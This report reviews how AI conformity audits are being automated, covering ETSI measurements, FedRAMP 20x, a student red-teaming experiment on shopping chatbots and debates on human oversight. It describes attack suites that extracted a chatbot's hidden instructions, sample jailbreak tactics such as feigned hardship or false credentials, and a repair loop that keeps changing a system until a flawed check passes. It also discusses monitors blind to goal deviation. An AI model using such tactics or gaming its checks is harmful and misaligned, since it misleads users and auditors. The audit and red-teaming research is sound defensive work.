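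Software carries out most of the remaining steps. In A2 it collects logs, model parameters and samples of output, and runs the measurements. In A3 it compares the results with the limits, and in A4 it produces a report and updates the conformity status. In A5 the company corrects any failure, and the next round of measurement shows whether the correction worked. A round can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to a warning sign such as a drop in performance. Stakeholders also review the reports, but by then the limits have largely determined the result.

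In ETSI's sample report, the ticket assistant is conformant even though the scanner finds personal data in 0.3% of the material and the written requirement allows no readable personal data. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that the engineers documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. But the 0.5% limit allows real leaks as well as false alarms. If the assistant writes 10,000 summaries a month and 0.3% of them really leak, 30 summaries a month expose someone's data and the assistant is still conformant. An assessor who disagrees with the limit can at least find it in the documentation and challenge it.

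In ETSI's other example, a model forecasts demand for an online shop. Customers' behaviour may drift away from the model's training data, and the team measures this drift with the population stability index. For each category in the data, the software multiplies the difference between the current share and the training share by the natural logarithm of their ratio, then adds up the results across categories. If orders were split evenly between two types of product in training but are split three to one now, the index is 0.25 × ln(0.75/0.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.27.

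An index above 0.25 means major drift by a common rule of thumb, and the team in the example set its limit at 0.20. In the sample report, the index is 0.27, so the status changes to temporarily non-conformant and the company has eight days to retrain the model on recent data. A program can do all this quickly and reliably. It is much less certain that 0.20 is the point at which the forecasts stop meeting the AI Act's accuracy requirement, because forecasts can stay accurate after the data shifts or become inaccurate without a shift.

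People can also narrow the assessment before it starts. If a company accepts a risk during A1 instead of reducing it, the assessment leaves that risk out, so even a perfect record on the dashboard covers only the risks the company chose to measure. ETSI does require a named owner with the authority to accept or reduce risks, which lets an outsider trace the decision to someone.

### Who reviews and who attests

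ETSI offers three assessment paths, which use the same automated measurements but differ in who judges them.

| Path | Who reviews the results | Who attests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider, based on the status it has recorded |
| Third-party assessment | An independent external body | Usually that body, for example in an audit opinion |
| Certification | An accredited certification body, which audits the report from one of the other paths and the evidence behind it | The certification body, by issuing a certificate |

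In all three, the provider defines the scope, leads the operationalization and runs the measuring infrastructure. Where applicable, an external assessor must verify or formally accept the scope and the measurement plan. An independent person can probably do more good at this stage than at any later one, because once the assessor has accepted a limit of 0.5%, every result below it will count as a pass.

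The argument that declared numbers are open to challenge also depends on who can see them. Under ETSI's documentation rules, a conformity assessment body receives the test protocols, results and audit logs, while people affected by the system receive public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety. A customer could therefore learn that the ticket assistant conforms without learning about the 0.5%.

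ETSI also describes a "living certificate". The certifier's software would monitor the evidence continuously and could update, renew or revoke the certificate by itself. The provider would be liable for supplying sound evidence, and the certifier for running the assessment and the decision rules correctly. This addresses the demand for accountability because a legal entity is still responsible for the result, but that responsibility is for the decision rules, and no person has to consider the individual case.

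Accredited certifiers in Britain and Germany couldn't currently offer the fully automatic version, because UKAS and DAkkS ban delegated decisions. A certifier could still let the software raise an alarm and have a person decide whether to withdraw the certificate.

### Governance-as-Code and its test against manual audits

ETSI leaves the tests to its users. Paul and Nandy's system, Governance-as-Code, supplies 43 yes-or-no criteria for testing generative AI. It applies them before release, at release and during operation, and most are linked to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

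Some of the criteria require a record to exist, such as the training data summary that the supplier of the underlying model must publish. Others sort the system's actions by how much human attention they need. Irreversible actions wait for approval, reversible ones of moderate risk go ahead and are reviewed later, and only a sample of the rest is checked. A third group sets the response to change. Minor signs of drift trigger an automatic repeat of the robustness tests within four hours, more serious signs also trigger a manual review within 48 hours, and a new capability triggers a full reassessment.

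The robustness criteria show how a vague legal standard becomes a number. The Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness, and Paul and Nandy turn this into a minimum pass rate on a suite of attacks:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_baseline is the level of robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop from that level the provider declares tolerable. The floor, τ_floor, is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one is available, a harmonised standard.

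Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks and tolerates a drop of 5 points, and that the floor is 85%. The threshold is then 90%, and a chatbot that resists 88% fails. If the provider had declared a tolerance of 12 points, the result would be 83%, so the floor would apply and the same chatbot would pass. The provider could also lower the threshold by claiming less in its documentation. Paul and Nandy insist on recording all three inputs with their sources so that an assessor can see them and object to any of them. But someone still has to choose the inputs, and an assessor can conclude little from the 88% without knowing how hard the attacks were.

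A less obvious choice is what counts as passing the fairness test. The software sends the same request many times, varying only the customer's apparent age, income, region or gender, and measures eight features of the answers, such as how cautious or directive they are. The system passes if no feature shows a statistically significant difference between groups, but significance depends on the number of requests as well as the size of the difference.

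The bank chatbot's 7-point gap was just significant with 400 conversations for each sex. With 100 for each, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the chatbot would pass with the same gap. A provider could comply more easily by testing less, unless someone also set a minimum number of requests. The software reports the size of each difference, though, so an attentive reader could notice the problem.

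Paul and Nandy tried the system on two products that companies were already using. One was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day, and the other wrote 3,500 pieces of marketing content a day. They compared the results with manual audits by lawyers and engineers. The software reproduced all eight manual findings on the chatbot and all four on the marketing system. The chatbot's audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged. Most of the time saved therefore came from automating the collection of evidence, which people still had to interpret.

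A program should be good at detecting many of the problems the audit found. The chatbot's team had not logged a setting that makes answers vary, could not trace the sources of a third of its fine-tuning examples, and had edited the chatbot's instructions three times without a compliance review. Other findings needed new tests. A suite of 200 attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions with 23% success and elicited prohibited advice with 8% success. Paul and Nandy report that both rates failed the threshold, but they don't give the threshold or the three inputs behind it, even though their paper argues for declaring such numbers.

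Full agreement with a manual audit is a good result, but two systems are a small sample, and the comparison can't reveal faults that both methods missed. Paul and Nandy also don't report how many of the software's flags were false alarms. People reviewed the failures, so nobody may have checked a criterion that was wrongly marked as passed. The findings also rest on Paul and Nandy's reading of the law, which regulators and courts have yet to confirm.

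The system also relies on someone having already decided whether the product is high-risk, because Paul and Nandy regard this as a legal judgment. This question was the first dispute in the audit of the bank's chatbot, and the software could not have resolved it. The trial does not test whether machines can choose what to test.

### A judgment hidden in a sample size

One of the eight findings on the advisory chatbot concerned human oversight. All 12,000 daily answers went to customers without review, and the team sampled 50 of them, or 0.4%. The software calculated how many the team should have sampled to detect a 5% deviation in quality at 95% confidence, and flagged 0.4% as far too low. Paul and Nandy don't give the required number, and "a 5% deviation in quality" has at least two reasonable meanings, which lead to very different sample sizes.

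It could mean that if 5% of the answers are faulty, the reviewers should have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer. The chance that all n answers in a random sample are sound is then 0.95ⁿ. This must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4, which means the team needs 59 answers.

Or it could mean the team should estimate the share of faulty answers to within 5 percentage points. The standard formula gives n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 384.2, so the team needs 385 answers. This assumes the least favourable case, in which half the answers are faulty. If the team could safely assume that the true share was near 5%, about 73 answers would be enough.

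On the first meaning, "far too low" would be harsh, because a sample of 50 is only nine short and has a 92% chance of catching at least one fault on any day. Two days' samples together have a more than 99% chance. On the second meaning, "far too low" is fair, because 50 answers give a margin of error of about 14 points. The team would need eight days to collect 385 answers, and it rebuilt the chatbot's document index every week, so the sample would mix answers from different versions of the index.

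In either case, the share of answers sampled is a poor guide to whether the sample is large enough. For 12,000 answers a day, the exact requirement on the second meaning is 373 instead of 385, and for 120,000 it would be about 384. If every company had to review 1% of its outputs, large services would review far more than they need to and small ones too few. Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every faulty answer they read. If they recognise only 70%, the first sample rises from 59 to 85.

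The right meaning of "5%" and "95%" depends on what the sample is for. A sample of 59 may be enough for a team that wants a daily alarm, while a regulator who wants to know how many customers received bad advice needs an estimate. Software can do either calculation, but those two figures don't determine which one to do. People can challenge a declared threshold only if the declaration also includes the question it was set to answer.

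### FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for US government agencies and now uses machine validation on a much larger scale. It examines security, so its certificate for an AI product is not evidence that the product's answers are fair or accurate. Security is also well suited to automated checks, because it is easier to establish whether a service restricts its network traffic than whether a chatbot discourages women from borrowing.

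*Automating the RMF*, a paper on lessons from FedRAMP's pilot, describes the programme's older process as a manual check at one point in time, which relied on static documents and struggled to keep pace with cloud software. The new route, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators. When FedRAMP proposed them, it explained that they summarise the security capabilities a service should have. They cover areas such as logging changes, restricting network traffic and replacing passwords with safer methods. For example, a provider could run a script that lists every account that still accepts a password.

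The rules FedRAMP issued in June (2026) require more automated checks for higher classes of certificate. The table also includes the former security levels, taken from *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and the number of certificates, taken from Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026).

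| Class | Former level | Automated methods for each indicator | Independent assessment within the past 3 months | 20x certificates by 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry class) | Optional | Optional | 7 |
| B | Low | At least 1 recommended | Required | 12 from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | At least 2 required | Required | 1 full, 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | At least 4 required | Required | None |

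Every applicant must submit a package showing the state of the service as the provider verified it within the previous seven days. The provider is accountable for everything in the package, including anything supplied by outside assessors and tools, and must apply in its own name. FedRAMP used to let assessors apply on a provider's behalf, but this caused confusion about who was responsible.

People still check the automated checks. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine security measures directly, reading the underlying code where appropriate, instead of relying on documents or screenshots. They must also confirm that the measures have the intended effect. A script that lists accounts with passwords may run correctly but miss a database its author forgot, which testing the script alone would not reveal. Assessors should also question the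 provider's experts and do their own research to test the answers, as part of what FedRAMP calls an "expert qualitative assessment".

FedRAMP then reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service. An agency must separately grant an Authorization to Operate before using it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that FedRAMP now calls its own decision a "certification" to avoid confusion between the two. Unlike ETSI's living certificate, 20x leaves these decisions to officials, who use the continuous evidence to make them.

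FedRAMP (2025) reported in August that 26 providers had taken part in the first pilot, more than its former authorization board had processed in its last four years. That comparison favors the new route because it sets applications received against applications processed. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP completed only 13 reviews during the pilot, because demand was unexpectedly high and a government shutdown then delayed the work. Reviewers were still needed even though evidence came faster, and their time became the bottleneck.

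A second pilot, at the moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what would count as a failure and assessors had reviewed the code behind the automated checks. But although the programme was built around automation, assessors still didn't know how deep or broad their testing needed to be. ISO/IEC 17065 leaves much the same question open.

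FedRAMP opened 20x to all cloud providers in summer 2026, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). On 2 November it celebrated the first full Class C certificate, awarded to the AI search company Perplexity. Will reports that nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. The first Class A certificate had come more than 17 months after FedRAMP announced 20x.

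These figures show that government assessors can work with machine-validated evidence, but the numbers measure activity rather than security. A fair test would compare breaches and missed faults under 20x with those under the older process. FedRAMP doesn't yet have data even on how widely agencies use the services from its pilots.

### Computational compliance

Marino and Lane would automate more than FedRAMP or ETSI does. In their design, a program called the Inspector checks an AI system against the law and reports any violation to a second program, the Mechanic. The Mechanic repairs the system, for example by removing faulty data, retraining the model or amending the documentation, and the Inspector checks it again. This repeats until no violation is found. Ideally, the repaired system would go back into use without a person testing it first, because waiting for that test would delay the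 repair.

The design makes the Inspector's mistakes more serious. If the Inspector's test is flawed, the Mechanic may keep changing the system until it passes, without fixing the problem. Marino and Lane recognise that a weak Inspector could approve inadequate repairs, and they rank a wrong finding of compliance as the worse kind of error. They also suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic, which would preserve some independence.

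So far this is a blueprint. To measure progress, Marino and Lane propose a benchmark of complete AI systems, some compliant and some not, for which human experts would supply the correct diagnosis of each violation. They concede that compliance may be too subjective for this, and that "gray areas" would put the value of the approach at risk. The bank's chatbot would be a hard case because it fails a limit of 5 percentage points but passes the four-fifths rule. Two competent experts could label it differently, and the Inspector's score on it would then depend on which expert the benchmark's makers had chosen.

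## The view that audit work should be divided task by task

Software could do most of the work of auditing the bank's chatbot, but it couldn't settle which fairness measure to use. Defenders of the third view conclude that each task in an audit should go to whoever does it well, rather than the whole audit going to a human or a machine.

On this view, audit tasks are automated, assisted or reserved. A machine does automated tasks without anyone reviewing each output. In assisted tasks, the machine proposes and a person decides. A person does reserved tasks without the machine. Both people and machines have known weaknesses. People can try only a tiny fraction of what users might type into a chatbot, and inventing harmful requests all day can distress them. Automated attackers don't tire, but they overlook harms specific to one line of business and may share the blind spots of the model they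 test.

### Six tasks and who does them

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) put the idea into practice in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* The team, which includes researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and eBay, built a system for auditing shopping chatbots. The system, called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, divides the work into six tasks.

| Task | Division | What the software does | What the person does |
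|---|---|---|---|
| Explore possible attacks | Assisted | The Scenario Generator proposes messages to send | The auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect the replies | Reserved | Nothing | The auditor decides whether to press on, change course or stop |
| Reflect on failures | Assisted | The Detector flags possible failures, with a type and a risk level | The auditor confirms or dismisses each flag |
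| Report the findings | Assisted | The Report Generator writes a draft | The auditor edits and submits it |
| Synthesize many audits | Automated | The Synthesizer sorts findings by attack strategy, failure type and product | Nothing |
| Review what matters | Reserved | Nothing | Staff responsible for the chatbot interpret the sorted findings |

For example, the Scenario Generator might suggest posing as someone whose mother can't afford her medication and asking which supplements could replace it. If the chatbot recommends a herbal product that "helps manage blood sugar", the Detector flags an unverified medical claim. Such a claim can be easy to miss in an otherwise sensible reply, so Park and colleagues have software flag possible problems for a person to judge. They also have software write the first draft of the report, because auditors find reports tedious and sometimes leave out valid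 findings.

The division started from earlier research on how ordinary users share the work of auditing AI systems. Park and colleagues revised the division over four months, in 15 sessions with three practitioners who had audited AI in e-commerce. The researchers present the result as a design choice and accept that other divisions are possible.

The tasks also depend on one another, which can be easy to miss in a table that gives each task its own row. The staff who review the findings start from categories assigned by the Synthesizer, so if it files privacy failures under "safety", they may never notice a privacy problem. They can open the original conversations, and the dashboard shows both verdicts where the auditor and the Detector disagreed, but they have to suspect a problem before they check.

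### The test with 71 students

In February 2026, 71 students on one university course audited a simulated shopping chatbot in two 12-minute sessions. In one they worked alone, and in the other they had the Scenario Generator, the Detector and the Report Generator. About half had this help in the first session, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. Most had never tried to break an AI system before.

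The average student's attack success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. In total, 11 of 248 attempts succeeded without help and 51 of 310 with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success in either session. A typical student made only about four attempts per session, so one success could change that student's rate by 25 points, but the difference across the class is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00045).

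Students also tried more attack strategies with help, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5. The class as a whole used every strategy both with and without help, so the software didn't lead it to any strategy it would otherwise have missed. A small team would gain more. Without help, only two of the 71 students claimed a professional credential to get past the chatbot's warnings, so a team of ten drawn at random from the class would have had a 74% chance of including neither. With help, at least four students tried each strategy, so such a team would have had at most a 54% chance of missing any particular one.

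The students mostly kept the software's judgments and draft reports. The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and students recorded the same type of failure on 264 of those (96%). Their severity ratings matched its risk level on 222 of the 275 (81%). When a draft report was available, students submitted it unedited in 150 of 160 cases. The median report grew from 16 words to 52 with AI, but one student admitted that with it "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Students rated 43% of assisted attempts high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones.

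Agreeing with the Detector would be harmless if it was right. Some students said it caught safety problems they would have missed, while another complained that it "wanted to over report". Nobody outside the experiment judged the conversations, so there is no independent ground truth to check the Detector against.

The study's figures on this point are hard to reconcile. The Detector flagged 275 attempts, but only 51 counted as successful. Unless the reported success rate is far too low, at most 19% of the flags pointed to a real failure, and students recorded the Detector's category for nearly all the false ones too. The labels may partly describe what an attack was meant to achieve, since even without help students rated 35 attempts high or critical but had only 11 successes. Park and colleagues don't explain the gap.

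The rise in attack success is also less certain than it looks. A language model decided whether each attack had succeeded by extracting the student's conclusion from their comments and final report. In the assisted session, that report was usually a machine-written draft based on the Detector's verdict. Messages that students wrote themselves were counted as successful 12.9% of the time in the assisted session and 4.4% in the unassisted one. Students may have learned from the suggestions, as several reported, or they may have been more willing to call a reply a failure once the Detector had done so. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from, which would separate the two explanations.

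The experiment has other limits as a guide to professional audits. The students were novices in a hurry, and most of their attacks were a single message. They got all three tools at once, so the experiment can't show which of them raised the success rate or the severity ratings. The chatbot and the tools all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have long overtaken, so a current Detector might well raise fewer false alarms. Because they ran on the same model, the chatbot and the tools may also share blind spots.

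### Material to think with and finished judgments

Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each tool produces. The Scenario Generator gives students ideas to work with, but they still have to pick an attack and decide where to take it next. The Detector and the Report Generator produce a finished judgment, which students only have to check. Both arrangements count as assisted in the table, and in both a person formally decides.

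The students' behaviour supports this distinction only in part. Twenty-one of them ignored the Scenario Generator and 17 mixed its suggestions with their own. But 33, nearly half the class, sent only its suggestions, so they let software choose their attacks too, or at least write them. Six students said the tool steered them, including one who began to write in "a similar style".

The better argument for the distinction may be that some mistakes are easier to catch than others. If the Scenario Generator proposes a useless attack, the chatbot's reply shows within seconds that it failed, and only one attempt is wasted. But a wrong verdict from the Detector goes into the draft, then the report, then the dashboard, unless the student stops to disagree.

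Tools can also support an auditor's judgment without recommending a verdict. Park and colleagues point to a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argues that AI should offer evidence and hypotheses to weigh instead of recommendations to accept or reject. For the bank's chatbot, such a tool might set two transcripts side by side, from a man and a woman with the same income and debts, and mark where the advice differs. The auditor would then decide whether the difference amounts to discouragement. The experiment didn't include a tool of this kind, so it's still a guess whether people would think harder with one.

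"Assisted" is a weak label because it covers both an auditor who rewrites a draft after reading every transcript and one who just clicks "submit". If 94% of drafts go through unchanged, reporting is close to automated in practice, even if the table lists it as assisted. A certifier that divides its work this way would need to track how often its staff change the software's output. It would also need to test them with known errors, because a low rate of changes could simply mean that the software is good.

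### What four practitioners asked for

Park and colleagues then interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems or assess their risks, all of whom worked at or with the same e-commerce company. In a session of about an hour, each person tried one or two attacks, read records from the student experiment and explored the dashboard.

They started in different places. One began with the most common type of failure and asked whether the model was at fault or a moderation filter was missing. Another put privacy, fairness and policy failures first because the team would escalate those even if they were rare. A third asked who had taken part in the audit and what "safety" covered, and the fourth looked at severity before frequency. This supports keeping the last task for people, since the right order depends on what each team is responsible for. It also makes the severity ratings matter more, because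 someone who sorts by severity would find the same chatbot much worse in the assisted records.

The practitioners cared less about the summary of failures than about being able to use it. They wanted success rates for each category and a way to see what the audit had covered. One asked whether the tool could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. A replay like that requires a record of all the messages in order, the context and the reasons for calling the result a failure.

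They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents themselves. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one of them said, referring to software that attacks a system to find its faults. They asked when the Scenario Generator's strategies had last been updated and whether they reflected current attacks. One worried that generated attacks "converge upon averages", so that many attempts would cover the same narrow range. Some feared that an auditing agent would be the first step towards replacing human auditors to save money.

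Park and colleagues conclude that auditors should record the version of every agent and prompt and evaluate each one regularly along with the system under test. Otherwise a company that finds fewer failures this year can't tell whether its chatbot improved or its Detector changed. UKAS already expects certifiers to validate their AI tools before using them, but a tool that was adequate at validation can become inadequate as attackers find new methods.

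### Three other ways to draw the line

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, divide tasks by where the information needed to judge them comes from. An "anchor" is their term for the point where outside information or a human-approved standard enters an automated system. They argue that if two runs of a system leave identical records but only one run kept to its goal, any monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, and so gets one wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. A fabricated citation, for example, looks the same on the page as a real one, and only a search of the literature can expose it.

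They grade tasks on how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how heavily accountability weighs. These grades lead to five tiers:

- If software can verify every output, as in proof checking, people approve the specification and the checker in advance.
- If people can verify only samples, as in content moderation, they design regular audits.
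- Long chains of actions need checks at intervals and before anything irreversible.
- Where the task is to set a goal, AI may advise, but the responsible person or institution decides.
- Where rules require someone to answer for a decision, as in medical sign-off, a person signs.

One job can fall into several tiers, so an auditor would grade each stage separately.

Li and colleagues offer a formula for the intervals between checks. If each step is correct with probability at least p, provided the earlier ones were, a stretch of L steps is free of error with probability at least p^L. To keep that probability from falling below a target τ, the stretch can be at most ln τ / ln p steps long, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13 steps, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error with 99% probability and never spoils correct work, the risk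 that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. If the checker corrects only 70% of errors, that bound rises to 72%. The schedule's reliability therefore depends on the people or programs doing the checking, so Li and colleagues want checkers' performance measured in the actual workplace.

Despite the paper's title, the argument about records doesn't show that the anchor must be human. A person who reads only the audit report is in the same position as a monitor that reads only the log, while a program that searches the literature can catch the false citation. Li and colleagues base their case for people on authority. They consider systems that serve human purposes and hold that only people or institutions can legitimately set those purposes.

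*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) starts from what an organisation loses when it removes a person. Its protocol, developed at the AI lab of the bank Santander, sets thresholds for automating a job. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%, normally through lower costs. Four risks are each scored from 0 to 1: loss of unwritten know-how, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and loss of trust. Each score must stay below 0.70, and their weighted average must stay below 0.60.

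The first gate that a job fails determines the outcome. A person keeps the job if the benefit is too small or the risk to know-how or resilience is too great. If regulatory exposure or the weighted average is too high, AI does the work under human supervision. If the job fails on trust, AI assists and the person decides. A job that passes every gate is automated. In the lab's examples, entering invoices scores 0.00 on know-how and is automated, while approving major design decisions scores 0.80 and stays with senior architects.

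One part of the resilience score seems backwards. The risk of automating a job goes down if the person doing it detects new kinds of threat, so the score makes an alert auditor easier to replace than an inattentive one.

The third approach makes formal authority decisive. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies to work out what a framework for auditing robustness should require. A system is robust if it still behaves acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. One of their 44 requirements is to define how far a person takes part in decisions about robustness. The person might only review the system, might be able to intervene, or might have final authority over its actions. The audit should also state how limits on what the person can see weaken their judgment.

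In a survey, 104 of 128 respondents (81.25%) agreed with the requirement that audits define levels of human involvement. But 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and the survey did not cover which level suits which decision. Respondents wanted involvement to depend on risk and the reviewer's expertise, and one warned against "rubber-stamping". The requirements have not yet been tested in a real audit.

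### One decision under four schemes

The certification decision on the bank's chatbot makes a good test, because accreditation rules already reserve it for people.

Park and colleagues don't list this task in their table, but they reserve the closest one, deciding which failures matter, for a human. Li and colleagues' tiers also leave the decision to a person, because the rules require someone to answer for it. Owotogbe and colleagues would have the audit state who has final authority, but they don't specify who that should be.

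The Santander protocol requires a calculation. Suppose the decision needs a good deal of expert judgment (4 on a scale of 5), involves exceptions in 30% of cases and draws on well-documented files (4 out of 5). It takes four years' experience and six months' training, several colleagues could make it, no further tasks depend on it, and a mistake would be critical. After rescaling, codifiability (how far someone could write the job down as rules) is 0.55, irreversibility 0.29 and criticality 0.53. The know-how score is then:

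0.4 × (1 − 0.55) + 0.3 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.53 ≈ 0.43

Resilience scores 0.02 if a colleague can step in, the decision can wait two days, the decider spots new threats and passes on 10% of cases, and no automated systems depend on the decision. Regulation scores 0.27 for a German certifier with one supervisory body, a binding requirement for a human, no past sanctions and a cost of €100,000 to bring people back. This assumes the decision doesn't directly affect customers, involve credit or handle sensitive data. Trust scores 0.53 if the team has five people and middling concern about morale, the decider never meets the client but signs a public certificate on which the firm's reputation depends, and the client expects a human. The weighted average is 0.29, which under the protocol means automating the decision if the savings reach 15%.

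Different answers to the regulatory questions wouldn't easily change this result. If an assessor argued that certifying a credit chatbot affects customers, involves credit and touches sensitive data, the regulatory score would still reach only 0.67. If all three answers are no, the score can't exceed 0.60, so a rule that requires a human can't close the gate by itself. Even if the gate closed, the result would be AI deciding under supervision, which the accreditation bodies also rule out.

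Rodríguez Arias and colleagues designed the protocol for jobs in financial services and expect other industries to recalibrate it, so a certifier could add a rule that legal requirements come first. Their separate warning about "automation debt" is harder to fix. It appears when machines do at least 80% of a process, measured by time, unless a regulation requires human involvement in a step that the protocol hasn't automated. If a person spends one hour of a 40-hour audit on a decision that legally requires human involvement, and machines do the other 97.5% of the work, the warning doesn't appear, however little the person examines.

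| Scheme | What is decisive | Who makes the certification decision | What the scheme rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Where the work needs human context | A person, if the decision counts as review | Earlier studies and 15 sessions with three practitioners; one experiment on the tools |
| Li and colleagues | Outside information and authority over goals | A person, where rules require one | Logical argument, a reliability model with illustrative values, and qualitative grades |
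| Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | What the organisation loses without a person | Software, on the inputs above | Weights and thresholds agreed within the lab; no validation results yet |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Authority defined in advance | Whoever the audit names | A review of 74 studies and a survey of opinion |

Only Park and colleagues watched people do audit work under their scheme, and they compared it with having no AI help, not with a different division of the same tasks. Researchers could compare divisions directly by planting known faults in a chatbot and having comparable teams audit it, each with the work divided differently. One team might see the Detector's flags from the start, while another would see them only after recording its own verdicts. Counting the faults each team found and its false alarms would show which division produced the more accurate audit.

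## The view that human review often gives false assurance

Each of the views so far depends on people catching mistakes, whether they approve the thresholds beforehand, confirm individual flags or make the final decision. Sceptics of human review doubt that people are good at this. If they aren't, a rule requiring a human reviewer may leave an audit no more accurate than the software alone, while everyone believes someone has checked it. If the audit turns out to be wrong, the reviewer gets the blame.

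### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the fullest statement of this view. It examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms in government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child neglect.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Green objects that almost any human involvement is enough to avoid such a rule, so it may encourage organisations to add a person who approves everything. Another 14 stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. Judges in several parts of the United States do depart from it, but often by detaining people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants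 more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

The other seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. They suggest that reviewers must have the authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green finds little evidence that this helps. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings already have the authority to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

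Part of the problem is that an organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff. It then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's errors, which is harder than making the predictions.

Green's other main objection is that the promise of human review makes a poor algorithm look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing, provided that they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough for that.

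Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision, and produce experimental evidence that people can oversee it. It would test laypeople first, then the staff who will do the job, and would keep monitoring the staff afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police.

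Much of this could apply to auditors. UKAS and DAkkS already expect a certifier to validate its AI tools and counter automation bias, and Green's approach would also require it to test its reviewers. Before using an LLM judge on the bank's credit chatbot, a certifier would have to measure how many of the judge's mistakes its staff catch. Public approval is harder to apply to a private certifier, although an accreditation body could examine and publish the results.

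Green's evidence predates today's language models, and much of it concerns predictions about what people will do, which nobody can check at the time. An auditor, by contrast, can read what the chatbot wrote, and that may matter a good deal. In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

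### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the person protects the system, or at least its reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators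 made the accident worse, but argues that the designers and managers had made it hard for them to do better.

The same question arose in 2018, when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona and its safety driver faced possible criminal charges. The driver's job was to watch a system that usually needed no help and to take over in an emergency.

An auditor could end up in a similar position. Suppose a certifier's reviewer approves the bank's chatbot after reading an AI-written report and 20 transcripts, and the chatbot later steers hundreds of customers into loans they can't afford. The reviewer's name is on the file, but the certifier's managers chose the LLM judge, decided which transcripts the reviewer would see and set how long the review could take.

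Regulators have not reduced anyone's responsibility in response to this concern. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, covers later guidance from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, which reminds firms and responsible individuals that their accountability for AI tools and audit quality is unchanged.

Holding the reviewer responsible seems fair when the reviewer is a partner in an audit firm, who can refuse to sign, order more work and object to a tool. It is less fair for a junior reviewer who gets a list of flags and one afternoon to clear them. Certification standards limit the problem by making the firm legally responsible, but the firm can still discipline the reviewer for a failure that its managers made likely. Elish's argument is therefore a reason to match responsibility to control, not to remove responsibility altogether.

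### People and AI against the better of the two

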